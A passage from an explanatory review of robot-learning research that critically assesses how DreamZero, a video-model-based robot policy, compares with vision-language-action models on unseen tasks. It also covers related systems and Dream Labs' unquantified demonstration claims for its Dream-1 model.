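DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the VLAs on the AgiBot's unseen tasks, but it had the same advantage on familiar ones. It kept 64% of its familiar-task score on unseen tasks, while the pretrained VLAs kept 59%. Most of its lead therefore comes from learning better from these recordings in general. The video model may well be why it learns better, but these results give little evidence that DreamZero is especially good at new tasks.

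On the Franka arm, DreamZero finished 9 of its 40 attempts at unseen tasks, GR00T N1.6 finished 5 and π0.5 finished 3. With so few successes, the differences could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues also use "unseen" fairly loosely, counting sock folding as a new task for a policy that has learned to fold shirts.

The VLAs earned partial credit because they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, a behavior also seen in the tests on instructions.

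### Were the comparisons matched?

The VLAs had at least as much robot data as DreamZero. Those that started from a VLM trained on exactly the same recordings, and the others had far more. The VLM-initialized versions' near-zero scores agree with the ablations of π0.5, which also needed data from other robots. In this paper, video pretraining together with frame prediction helped the policy more than thousands of hours of extra robot recordings.

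Model size was not matched in the main tests. In a smaller experiment, Ye and colleagues built 5B and 14B VLAs from the first halves of larger VLMs and tested them on easy, familiar tasks such as picking up fruit. Both VLAs scored 0%, while DreamZero scored 50% with a 14B video model and 21% with a 5B one. This rules out size as the whole explanation for DreamZero's advantage. However, all of these models trained on about an eighth as many examples as in the main experiment, and the VLAs' failure to pick up fruit after 500 hours of data may point to a poor training recipe. Because the VLAs failed even on familiar tasks, the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to new ones.

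The comparison also changes two things at once. DreamZero starts from the weights of a video model, and it has to predict frames as well as actions, which gives it much more to learn from each robot recording. The ablations vary size, architecture and the variety of the data (500 hours of varied recordings scored 50%, against 33% for 500 hours of repetitive ones), but they don't include a DreamZero that starts from random weights or one that predicts only actions. Without those, we can't separate the effect of pretraining on web video from the effect of learning to predict frames.

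The researchers also continued training the policy on video of nine unseen tasks without action data, which VLAs usually can't do. Twelve minutes of video of people doing the tasks raised task progress from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of a different robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so the gains are uncertain, and the tasks were no longer unseen once the policy had trained on the videos. If the gains hold up, teaching a robot a task could take a few minutes of filming instead of hours of operating it.

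π0.7 offers a cleaner test of whether it helps to picture the result first, because the same policy can run with subgoal images or without them. The images helped with unusual instructions and with folding shirts on the UR5e, and they were essential for moving food from the microwave back to the fridge, the reverse of a trained task. They made little difference on the short new tasks. So predicted images can help a VLM-based policy too, mainly when words leave the goal unclear or the robot's habits point the other way.

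### Video-based policies under other shifts

Cosmos Policy also builds on a pretrained video model and has been compared with π0.5 outside the DreamZero paper. On LIBERO-Plus, it did about as well on the standard tasks but worse under five of the seven kinds of change, most of all with new starting poses. It had a clear lead only with noisy images.

π0.5 had trained on far more varied robot data than most of its rivals, so these results don't show that a VLM is the better starting point. They also leave the task unchanged, and new movements are where video ought to help most. They do count against the broader idea that knowing how things move makes a policy robust in general. Xie and colleagues' alignment score predicted success about equally well for VLAs and world-action models, so how well a model's features fit robot motion may matter more than whether they came from images or video.

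Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero has trouble with tasks that allow less than a centimeter of error, such as inserting a key. They hope its successors will do better and point to Cosmos Policy's results on more precise tasks.

Several of the people behind DreamZero have since founded Dream Labs. In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026), the company announced Dream-1, a world-action model that customers can rent from $3 an hour. Dream Labs claims that, on robots with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers, the model can perform tasks it was never shown without any data from the new robot. The founders trace the idea to DreamZero, which learned to control a new robot from 30 minutes of recordings and then followed instructions about objects that did not appear in those recordings.

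The evidence consists of clips. In some, partners in places such as Shenzhen, Paris and Jakarta use Dream-1 to stack cups, fold a box or pull out a tissue. In others, the company's own robots hang up a mug and fold shirts. One clip shows a PR2, a research robot that first appeared 18 years ago. The clips run at three to eight times normal speed and come without success rates, and the company labels the simulated ones as picked rollouts. Many of the tasks, such as stacking and folding, are common in robot datasets, so, as with the air fryer, the model may have been trained on similar tasks. Anyone can now rent the model, so outside researchers can test it on tasks they choose and count the failures.
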